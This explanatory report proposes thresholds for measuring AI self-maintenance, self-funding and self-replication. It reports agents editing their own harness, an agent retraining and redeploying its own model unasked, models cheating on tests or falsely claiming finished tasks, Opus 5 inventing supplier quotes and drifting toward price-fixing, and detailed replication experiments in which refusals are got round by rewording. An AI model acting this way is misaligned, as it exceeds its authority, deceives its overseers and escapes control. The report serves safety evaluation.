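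To undo a change to its software, an agent may need information that the change erases. If it raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, for example, it must record the 30 beforehand. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had an open-weight model write changes to an agent's harness for 600 tasks, along with a procedure for reversing each change. It then tested the reversals from a range of starting conditions. Of the 478 changes that achieved their purpose, 197 (41%) had reversals that failed this test. Letting the model try again with the usual kinds of feedback fixed none of them.

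The main obstacle was the model's limited set of undo commands, which covered settings, instructions and tools, but not files, network connections or the order in which components run. When Sah and colleagues added commands for these, the model repaired 142 of the 143 failures that had needed them. The study is a preprint and uses a simplified harness, so the percentages may not carry over to a real server, but it suggests that engineers could make the undo step much more reliable without waiting for a better model.

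### How long a job a model can finish

The planted flaws were mostly short jobs. Maintaining software for a year would also involve long ones, such as moving a program off a database that nobody supports any more. METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how long a job a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work by how long people take, and the model may finish far sooner.

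The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Measuring the horizon requires some tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

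Later models have made the problem worse. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending heavily on how it treats the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026).

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of them are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's original chart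 had shown the time horizon doubling every four months. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at programming, where a computer can check the answer.

For self-maintenance, a 50% success rate is far too low. The curve has roughly this form, where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

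*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. Then *k* is about 0.86, and the model reaches 95% only on tasks of about half an hour. This is a rough estimate, because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. But a model that can complete two days' work in about half of its attempts may still be unsafe to leave alone with an hour's work on the only copy of a database.

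### Programs that rewrite their own harness

So far, AI systems have mostly repaired software other than their own. "AI that improves itself" usually refers to an agent that edits its own harness but not its weights.

The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in 2025. It starts with one simple programming agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, the program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. It uses that agent's record of failed tasks to propose an improvement, and the agent then edits its own code to make it. The new version attempts a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive even if its score has dropped, because a weak version sometimes leads to a better one.

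After 80 rounds, the score on a sample of SWE-bench problems had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the program had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files. The gains are large, but the starting agent was very basic, and people supplied the test problems and the procedure for choosing which versions to keep. The agents could not change that procedure.

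Other systems make similar changes with simpler designs. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), a post on the blog tianpan.co, describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which at first rewrote a whole file to change one line. It then gave itself an editor that changed only the relevant lines. Live-SWE-agent adds and discards tools while working on a problem.

*Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of self-modification into a fixed cycle of proposing, assessing and committing changes. The system examines a record of its work and writes a new version of something it has chosen to change, such as a prompt, a tool or a memory setting. The old version stays in use while the system assesses the new one. The system commits the new version only if that version passes, recording it under a new version number and making it available for later work. The old version remains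 in storage so that the system can restore it.

The gains depend on the model. On a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o went from 95 correct answers to 115 by revising its prompts and solutions, while the stronger Gemini 3 Flash went from 175 to 179. In these tests, the same model that wrote an answer also judged it, without seeing the correct one. The protocol can restore old versions, but if a bad prompt led Dana to send forty clients the wrong invoice, restoring the old prompt wouldn't recall the invoices. The published examples cover only updates that the system accepted and kept using, so they don't show the system recovering from an update that broke something.

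A model's approval of its own change is weak evidence that the change is good. *PACE* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that rewrote a working procedure so that it double-checked answers but left out information the task needed. The new version ran without errors but gave worse answers. PACE therefore lets small models edit their prompts freely but accepts a change to their control logic only if it raises the score on separate test questions by a set margin. With this rule, three small models improved by up to 9.2% relative to their original scores. The gain is modest, but a program would need this kind of check if nobody were around to notice that it had made itself worse.

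### An agent that retrained its own model

Changing the weights is different, because nobody can read them and see what has changed. In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular reported an experiment in which a programming agent changed a model's weights without being asked to. The agent and the application it had to maintain ran on the same open-weight model. The application was supposed to translate plain English into a made-up query language called kelp, and at first it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly.

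The agent concluded that the model was the problem. It trained the model further and deployed the new version, which replaced the model behind both the application and future copies of the agent. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* states that the instructions never mentioned training or deployment. The agent did have access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. Agents were more likely to propose training when they had such tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered an obvious fix. Capable models often proposed training but were less reliable at carrying it out.

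*Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) describes an agent that retrained its existing model to complete a task, not to make itself more capable. The headline could suggest that the agent swapped in a different model. As side effects in other runs, the retrained model memorised sensitive information and could repeat it later without access to the source, and retraining removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Each change affected every service that used the model.

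Irregular's experiment is the clearest case here of an agent carrying out every step of changing its own weights, from diagnosis to deployment. But the case is narrow, because a model can learn an invented query language from some examples and a little training, while improving it in general takes research.

### AI systems that do AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to determine Claude's share. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting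 four to eight hours.

Both figures come from companies that benefit from impressive results. Independent tests have found weaker performance, though some are already dated. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made very fast. It then compared each model's costs with those of people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model was cheaper than people only below a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

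In its November update, METR tested judgment more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This matters because every self-improving system described above depends on a test to determine which changes to keep. If people have to write those tests, the systems can improve only at what people have thought to measure.

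None of this evidence shows a self-sustaining loop, in which AI systems choose a research direction, run the experiments, judge the results and train a better successor that can do the same, all without people. METR estimates that AI has helped nearly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic has many human researchers using that AI. Faster research with people in charge could still lead to a self-sustaining loop, perhaps soon, but a program on a rented server would not have Anthropic's researchers or processors.

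### Has any system reached the threshold?

Dana would need none of that research to meet the threshold for self-maintenance, only to keep its harness and host software working. Here is the example threshold, set out by the eight decisions from the previous section:

| Decision | Self-maintenance threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A program keeps running for a year after its owner stops maintaining it | Not shown; the systems in DARPA's final had to last six days, and some failed |
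| Capability | Finds, repairs and deploys fixes to its own software | Shown in pieces and on small changes, not as a dependable whole |
| Conditions | One Linux server, administrator rights, 24 hours and $20 of model use per fault, no human help | Speed and independence look achievable; cost was far too high in 2025 |
| Tasks | 100 planted faults without published fixes, half in the harness and half in the host software | Only partly tested; DARPA's final covered security flaws in other people's programs |
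| Measure | One attempt per fault, with everything else still working a day later | Doubtful, because so many wrong fixes pass automatic tests |
| Level | 95 faults repaired | Not reached; seven systems together patched 68% in 2025 |
| Level for action | 80 faults repaired | Unknown, and possibly reached since |
| Testing | Outsiders, every three months | Not met by DARPA's final, which outsiders ran but only once |

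The "unknown" deserves the most attention. The 68% dates from August 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about three hours, and the horizon has since grown at least fivefold. Better models would probably write better patches, though they would not necessarily stop a disk from filling up. It would be unwise to assume today's systems are still below 80%. Testing them on 100 planted faults would cost little compared with DARPA's competition.

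## Measuring whether an AI can pay for its own computing and electricity

A program that could repair every fault on its server would still stop when its money ran out. Resource autonomy is easier to define than self-maintenance because it depends on whether income covers expenses. It is harder to test, though, because a fair test takes months and real money.

### The break-even calculation

To reach level 2 in the scheme of Qu and colleagues, an agent has to earn enough to cover its running costs, which can be high. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent rents eight of the specialised processors that run large models, at $2.50 an hour each. A month has about 730 hours, so the rent is about $14,600. If the processors and their cooling draw 10 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the month's electricity costs $730, or 5% of the rent. If the agent got its electricity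 free, it would still need almost $13,900 a month for the rest of the rent, which mainly pays for the processors.

The scarce resource for a single agent is money to pay for processors. Electricity can be the tighter limit for a company building huge data centres, because it may wait years for a grid connection however much it offers to pay. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the cost of computing, including energy, the only intrinsic limit on how far AI agents could multiply.

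Covering costs on average isn't enough, because an agent also has to survive its bad months. Suppose that Dana, the bookkeeping program, charges forty firms $400 a month each and that the eight processors are its only expense. It makes an average surplus of $1,400. If *m* is the average monthly surplus, *s* is the standard deviation of the surplus from month to month and *B* is the money in reserve, the chance of ever running out is roughly

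*e*^(−2*mB*/*s*²)

With a standard deviation of $4,000, a reserve of $5,000 leaves Dana with a 42% chance of eventually going broke. A reserve of $17,000 cuts this to about 5%. If Dana only broke even on average, it would eventually go broke however much it had saved. The formula assumes that one bad month doesn't make the next more likely, which is optimistic. If Dana sent all forty firms the wrong invoice, for example, many might leave at once.

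### Who controls the electricity

A cloud company buys electricity in bulk and includes it in the rent, so its customers aren't billed for it separately. When an agent pays a model's developer for each use, the price covers the processors as well as the electricity.

To literally control its electricity, an agent would need a contract with a utility or power producer and an account to pay the bills from. It would also need a grid connection approved by the network operator, equipment such as transformers and backup batteries, and people to install and repair that equipment. An agent with money could buy most of this, but slowly, and only through a person or company that can sign contracts.

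AI already controls some cooling and power equipment. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was running the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a local control system checked against safety limits before applying them. Google's operators could take back control at any time. Tesla's Autobidder software also trades electricity for the owners of large batteries. In both cases the software manages electricity on behalf of the equipment's owner, who can switch it off. A report that AI "runs the power" at a data centre is therefore weak evidence that any AI has its own electricity supply.

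Whoever owns the computer an AI runs on can still turn it off. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so, as Ball points out, someone could have physically cut the power.

### Profit in a simulation

The best-known test of whether an AI can earn money is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that sets AI agents to run businesses. In the test, an agent operates a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, such as ordering stock, but the agents often got worse as the simulation went on. Backlund and Petersson designed the test mainly to measure whether models stay coherent over long periods, but they also noted that acquiring capital and managing resources are skills that can be used for harm as well as good.

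The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that a model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000, according to Futurism. Claude Opus 5 later set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is about 18% of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could reach. The estimate is not a measured human baseline, which would require people to play the game.

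Opus 5 also did things that could ruin a real business. It invented quotes from competitors when negotiating with suppliers. It moved towards price-fixing after recognising that this might break American antitrust law. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines, it paid only $8.54 to customers who wanted refunds. Real suppliers can check a quote, and real customers can dispute a charge or sue, so a simulation in which such tactics make money will overstate what an agent could earn.

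*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but made less money. Andon Labs, which ran the test, suspected that the lower earnings came from longer reasoning rather than greater honesty. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often and probably lost more information. With less reasoning it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

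*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which one agent manages 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, homes, shops and offices for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The agent chooses from 1,372 products, and orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse. Sending someone to restock a machine costs 35 yuan, and selling an expired product brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. Restocking every machine daily would cost the equivalent of the agent's starting cash in 57 working days.

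Shi and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that can code could write such a program and run it for almost nothing.

The simulator is more realistic than most. It uses sales records from 99 real machines, and its total sales came within 0.7% of the real figure in a test on later data. But its assumptions about how customers react to prices have no such support, and an agent could profit from a mistake in them.

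AutoVend scores an agent on its final cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock. The score leaves out the cost of running the model, which Shi and colleagues report separately, and including it changes how the models rank. A self-funding agent would have to cover that cost before it made a profit.

### Profit with human help

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the test into the real world with Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that Claude could find suppliers, answer requests, set prices and manage stock, but lost money in the first phase because it made mistakes and customers exploited discounts. Business improved in the second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed the model, instructions, tools and division of roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much the better model helped.

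At a similar kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, one agent worked as shopkeeper and another as chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop that an agent named Luna manages using Claude. Luna received $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. After five months, Luna had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs had to pay Anthropic about the same amount to use Claude. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was "down $62,000" after four months, possibly because somebody confused the money lost with the money left.

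Even on the more favorable figures, the shop's entire revenue would barely have covered Luna's model use, at about $4,000 a month, leaving nothing for stock, the three employees or the $7,500 monthly lease. Luna's pricing probably didn't help, since etailment reports that it charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

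People did much of the work that kept Luna in business:

- Andon Labs' founders provided the money and committed to a three-year lease.
- The company helped with permits and formally employs the staff, who have guaranteed pay.
- It stepped in several times when Luna overlooked labour law.
- Employees unlock the shop, fill the shelves and remind Luna of things it forgets.

Luna also let one employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts because it had lost track of its attendance policy. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, called this a persistent weakness of AI agents, which often fail to act until someone prompts them. This weakness would hurt a self-funding agent more than it hurt Luna, because a self-funding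 agent would have no company like Andon Labs to prompt it.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost money faster. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that an agent named Mona spent about $38,000 in its first months and took in $9,000. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. It ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time, and its orders became more cautious after Andon Labs switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

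These shops are informative but unfair tests of whether an agent can support itself. New shops often lose money under human owners too, and an agent that only had to survive wouldn't take on a $7,500 lease.

### Agents that sell online work

An agent that works online has lower expenses. Qu and colleagues cite benchmarks of freelance and other paid work, including the Remote Labor Index, as evidence that agents can earn enough on a range of tasks to cover their running costs. But they note that most of these benchmarks give the agent one isolated task at a time, while a real freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price, get paid and find the next job.

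They also mention a real agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, or $870 a month if the income lasted, which would cover the $730 electricity bill in the earlier example but only 6% of the rent. However, $870 a month might be enough to run a small model on a cheap server, so any threshold has to account for model size. Ball doubts that such income would last, because competing agents would bid the price of gig work down until it barely covered their costs.

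Results from trading are harder to interpret because traders can get lucky. Suppose 1,000 agents each bet $100, double or nothing, on five coin tosses in a row. About 31 will end up with $3,200, and their owners may believe they have found a strategy. A test has to count every agent launched, including the hundreds that went broke.

### Conway's automatons

Conway Research, a project by the developer Sigil Wen, launched the best-known attempt at a self-funding agent, the "automaton", in February 2026. It could supposedly fund itself by selling software products, trading on prediction markets, registering domain names, cold-calling businesses and running online shops, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026). Conway Research says the automaton needs no human operator and "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

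In an update to the same document, Wen says that he has bought more servers to house automatons, so he supplied at least the hardware. An automaton could still pay for its use of the servers, but Wen could remove it from them. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an anonymous post, describes the project as an open-source body with a closed-source "vital system". On that description, downloading the automaton's program doesn't provide everything it needs to keep running.

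There is much less evidence about income. In an interview that TBPN Digest (2026) summarises, Wen was vague about which strategies made money, for the same reason that human traders keep quiet about theirs. He expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well. Wen could reasonably keep an automaton's strategy secret and still publish its total income and expenses. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell a profitable automaton from one that is spending its owner's deposit.

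Another project from that month was an AI cartoonist called Sovra. Its makers write in EigenCloud's *Sovra* that it "earns for its survival" with help from human contributors, so it is a poor example of an agent that supports itself alone.

These early attempts are a poor guide to what today's agents can do. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in a November 2026 report that agents had limited abilities when Conway launched but have advanced considerably since, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*.

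### Wallets and identity checks

An agent that earns money also needs somewhere to keep it. Banks open accounts for people and companies whose identity they have checked. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, and that holder can be a program. No bank can close the wallet. Some services accept cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Qu and colleagues also point to two payment systems, x402 and Google's AP2, that could let software authorise and make payments without a person.

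The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw that reportedly rented a server through a Bitcoin payment network and used its own wallet to buy model access without human approval or a credit card. The company that sold the access called this the first documented case of an agent buying credits from it autonomously. These purchases suggest that the agent could spend money, but they don't establish whether it had earned any.

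Identity checks still stop agents at other points, including outside online platforms. In Sweden, almost every business step, from signing a contract to applying to an authority, requires BankID, a digital identity tied to a person's national number. Mona couldn't get one and had to look for workarounds, ynet reports. Luna once offered to send an employee a pay advance through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account.

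An agent can get around these checks most easily by using a person's account, but that person can cut it off, as any other sponsor could. It could also pretend to be human or hire somebody to open accounts.

Ball wants to give agents lasting identifiers, most of them tied to a responsible person. Agents without an owner could also get an identifier and trade legally, while criminal agents could lose their assets and their access to legitimate markets. He opposes a complete ban on self-funding agents because he thinks it would push them into crime. His plan would make it easier for an honest agent to support itself, so the warning sign might appear sooner, but the authorities would also know which agents to watch.

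### A threshold for resource autonomy

The money and computing power that an agent uses can reach it in three ways, and a test should record them separately:

- **Granted:** a sponsor provides them, as Andon Labs provided Luna's $100,000.
- **Earned:** the agent sells something that buyers willingly pay for, as the blog-writing agent did.
- **Taken:** the agent gets them by theft, fraud or breaking into computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over a cluster at Hugging Face.

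Apart from a small starting grant, only earned resources should count towards this threshold. Money from an invented quote like those of Opus 5 would count as taken, so testers have to inspect an agent's deals as well as its bank balance. An agent that doesn't earn enough to pay for its computing and electricity might still keep running on resources it takes. Testers can examine some of the skills for that separately, for instance with RepliBench's tasks on obtaining resources.

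As in the self-maintenance example, the harm is a program that outlasts its sponsor by a year, and the figures below are illustrative. A grant covering two months' expenses protects an agent from an unlucky start but is too small to fund it for the year. The rule about the model prevents an agent from passing by sitting idle or by switching to a model too weak to be a concern.

| Decision | Resource autonomy threshold | Verdict |
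|---|---|---|
| Harm | A program keeps running for a year after everybody stops paying for it | Not shown |
| Capability | Earns enough to cover all its expenses, including model use | Shown in part: agents end simulations with money, and one earned about $200 in a week |
| Conditions | A wallet, internet access and a grant of two months' expenses; no other help unless the agent pays for it | Not met by Luna or Mona, which relied on Andon Labs' money, staff and legal identity |
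| Tasks | Any lawful business in real markets, running a model at least as capable as the original every day | Partly tested; Andon Market is a real shop, but a costly kind of business |
| Measure | The share of all the agents launched that survive the year on earned money | Unknown; Wen expects most automatons to fail |
| Level | 11 of 20 agents | No public evidence that any group has reached it |
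| Level for action | 5 of 20 agents cover their expenses for three months | Unknown, especially for cheap agents that sell online work |
| Testing | Outsiders, with a new group of 20 every three months | Not done; Andon Labs' shops test single agents with the company's help |

On the public evidence, AI agents can make a profit in a simulation but have lost money in real shops, even with human help. Nobody has shown one supporting itself alone for long. The most likely exception is an agent much smaller than Luna. If a program needs only $50 a month for a cheap server and a small model, selling a few hundred blog posts a month at 10 cents each would cover that. Such a program could already be running without anyone having published its accounts.

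## Measuring whether an AI can copy itself and keep running

Even if a program can pay its bills, the company that rents it a server can delete it in a minute. Running copies on other companies' servers makes the program less dependent on any one of them. Suppose each host has a 50% chance of finding and deleting its copy within a month. If one copy runs on each of ten unrelated hosts, the chance that at least one survives the month is 99.9%.

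That calculation assumes the copies are independent. If all ten copies of Dana, the bookkeeping program, paid their rent from one account, closing that account would stop all ten. They would also share Dana's faults, so an expired certificate could stop them all at once.

A copy of the harness alone relies on somebody else to run the model, so replication here means setting up a working copy of both the weights and the harness on another machine. Copying only the harness is much easier. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that weight files are very large and that some AI companies have begun to guard against their theft, while agents like OpenClaw could spread without copying any weights.

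Persistence, meaning that a system keeps running despite faults or attempts to stop it, is a separate ability from self-copying. A program may run for years on a forgotten server without ever copying itself, and one that copies itself quickly may be gone in a week if each copy is easy to find. The population tends to grow if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it, and dies out if that average stays below one, as with an infectious disease. Low success rates are therefore more worrying than they look. A program that succeeds in only 6% of its attempts needs about 17 attempts, on average, to replace itself, and software can make that many quickly if it has enough targets.

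### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published the main set of component tests in 2025. Black, Stickland and colleagues worked out which abilities an AI would need to replicate across the internet. They grouped these into four domains, which they divided into 20 task families and 86 tasks. The examples and results below come from *RepliBench*, AISI's summary of the work.

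| Domain | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account, including simulated email and text-message checks | Good at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency; failed every identity check |
| Copying out weights | Move a model's weights to another server past security of varying strength | Failed against the more realistic defences |
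| Replicating onto computers | Install copies across a network, each of which must be able to do the same | Weak |
| Persisting | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak, especially at setting up agents that keep running |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, passed the 50% mark in 15 task families, but in only nine on the hardest version of each task. For the identity check, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. Some models tried to draw the card from simple shapes. AISI expected scores on this task to rise soon because better image generators came out after the test.

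Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating, though they were improving rapidly. The scores may have understated the models' abilities, because some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, and others detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

AISI's later tests found much higher success rates. Air and colleagues report that success on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that AISI saw no model spontaneously try to replicate. The 60% figure predates every model released in 2026.

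AISI designed RepliBench to rule out self-replication. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but AISI does not claim that a model with high scores on every component can. The benchmark therefore becomes less useful as models improve and their scores rise.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, describes an agent that detected weaknesses in about 80% of cases, exploited 53% of those it detected, and then copied itself 88% of the time using some ready-made tools, so it completed the whole sequence about 37% of the time.

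Other failures happen at the handover between steps. When Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B, a large open-weight model, it gained full control of the target machine in 30 of 47 runs. It then had to hand the copying over to a second agent, which never started in half of those 30 runs.

### Experiments with the whole task

Pan and colleagues' agents already had access to the target machine, so they could skip the hardest part, which is gaining that access. A model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights), small enough to run on a single server, succeeded in 70% of attempts. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the group's work, finds gaps in its statistics and describes the copying as little more than an agent using a command line to move and run files, write simple scripts and check for errors. But it accepts that the work plausibly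 shows that AI systems can copy themselves. The simplicity of these steps offers little reassurance, because it means a system needs no rare skill to replicate once it has a machine to copy itself to.

Air and colleagues, from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, removed the free access in their study of May 2026. Each run placed an agent on one server and a weakly protected target on another. The agent received one instruction, to get into the target and install a working copy of a model and its harness there, and nobody helped it afterwards. The researchers tracked eight milestones, from finding the target to getting a reply from the new copy. Here is how three generations of Anthropic's Claude did, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

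| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Success rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, far more than chance could explain even with so few runs. The table shows that all three models could break into these targets almost every time, so a test of hacking skill alone would have missed the improvement. The oldest model usually failed to move the weights across, the next usually failed to get the copy to answer, and the newest usually succeeded at both.

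OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, in 47 and 85 runs, but GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36.

Air and colleagues had these closed models install Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because the models run on their makers' computers and had no access to their own weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can set up a copy of another model. To copy itself, it would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which this experiment did not test.

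The open-weight models also copied themselves, though less reliably. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, using a single data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A slightly larger model from the previous version of the same family failed in all 25 runs, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31. The sample is small, but it suggests that cheap models are getting better at copying themselves, as expensive ones are.

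Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. They present this chain as a demonstration and give no success rate. In more systematic tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, copies succeeded against their own targets in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

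The targets were much easier to break into than most real companies' systems. Each had one planted weakness and stored the login details the agent needed next, and nobody was monitoring it. The instruction named the target, so no agent had to search the internet for a suitable machine. The study is good evidence that models can copy themselves, but weak evidence about how often they could get into a machine worth copying themselves to.

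### Fifteen television boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, October 2026) reports that small models may be only months from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of the replication process separately.

In one test, researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 off-brand TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory, so each held two of the model's layers and passed its results to the next, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, a million tokens would take about a month. The test shows that $825 of neglected household electronics can run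 a fairly capable model, though very slowly. The researchers had set up the boxes, and the model didn't spread anywhere.

Another part tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, which ordinary malware can't do unless its author planned for that hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from a hobbyist's computer board to a data-centre server. When it could pass notes from one generation to the next, its success rate rose from about 45% to 84% in the best case, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic*. This is an advantage over older malware, but setting up a model on a machine is easier than getting into the machine and then moving on to another.

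The spreading test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman had removed the login check from the devices, and they call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself, because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. Holding it would take more than 250 TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each.

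The study found one model that could spread and others that could fit on cheap devices, but none that could do both. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

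This forecast is plausible given how quickly the small Qwen models improved, but it concerns performance on a test without logins. A small model could match GLM-5.2 on that test and still fail against a TV box with a decent password. Anthropic sells closed models and its warning is about open-weight ones, so a repeat of the experiment by someone without that commercial interest would be useful.

### Who would start it

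Replication could begin in two ways, with different obstacles. In the simpler one, a person launches an open-weight model with instructions to spread. Criminals already release worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, and a worm built on an open-weight model wouldn't have to steal any weights. Refusals are a weak barrier because anyone who holds the weights can train them away. Qwen models often declined Air and colleagues' instructions as unauthorised access, but rewording the task could get around this.

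In the other case, an AI starts to replicate on its own initiative. METR described this danger in 2024 as the "rogue replication threat model", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the model's weights from the company guarding them, then find enough hardware to run them. It might avoid the theft by using an open-weight model instead, but then a different and probably weaker model would be pursuing its goal.

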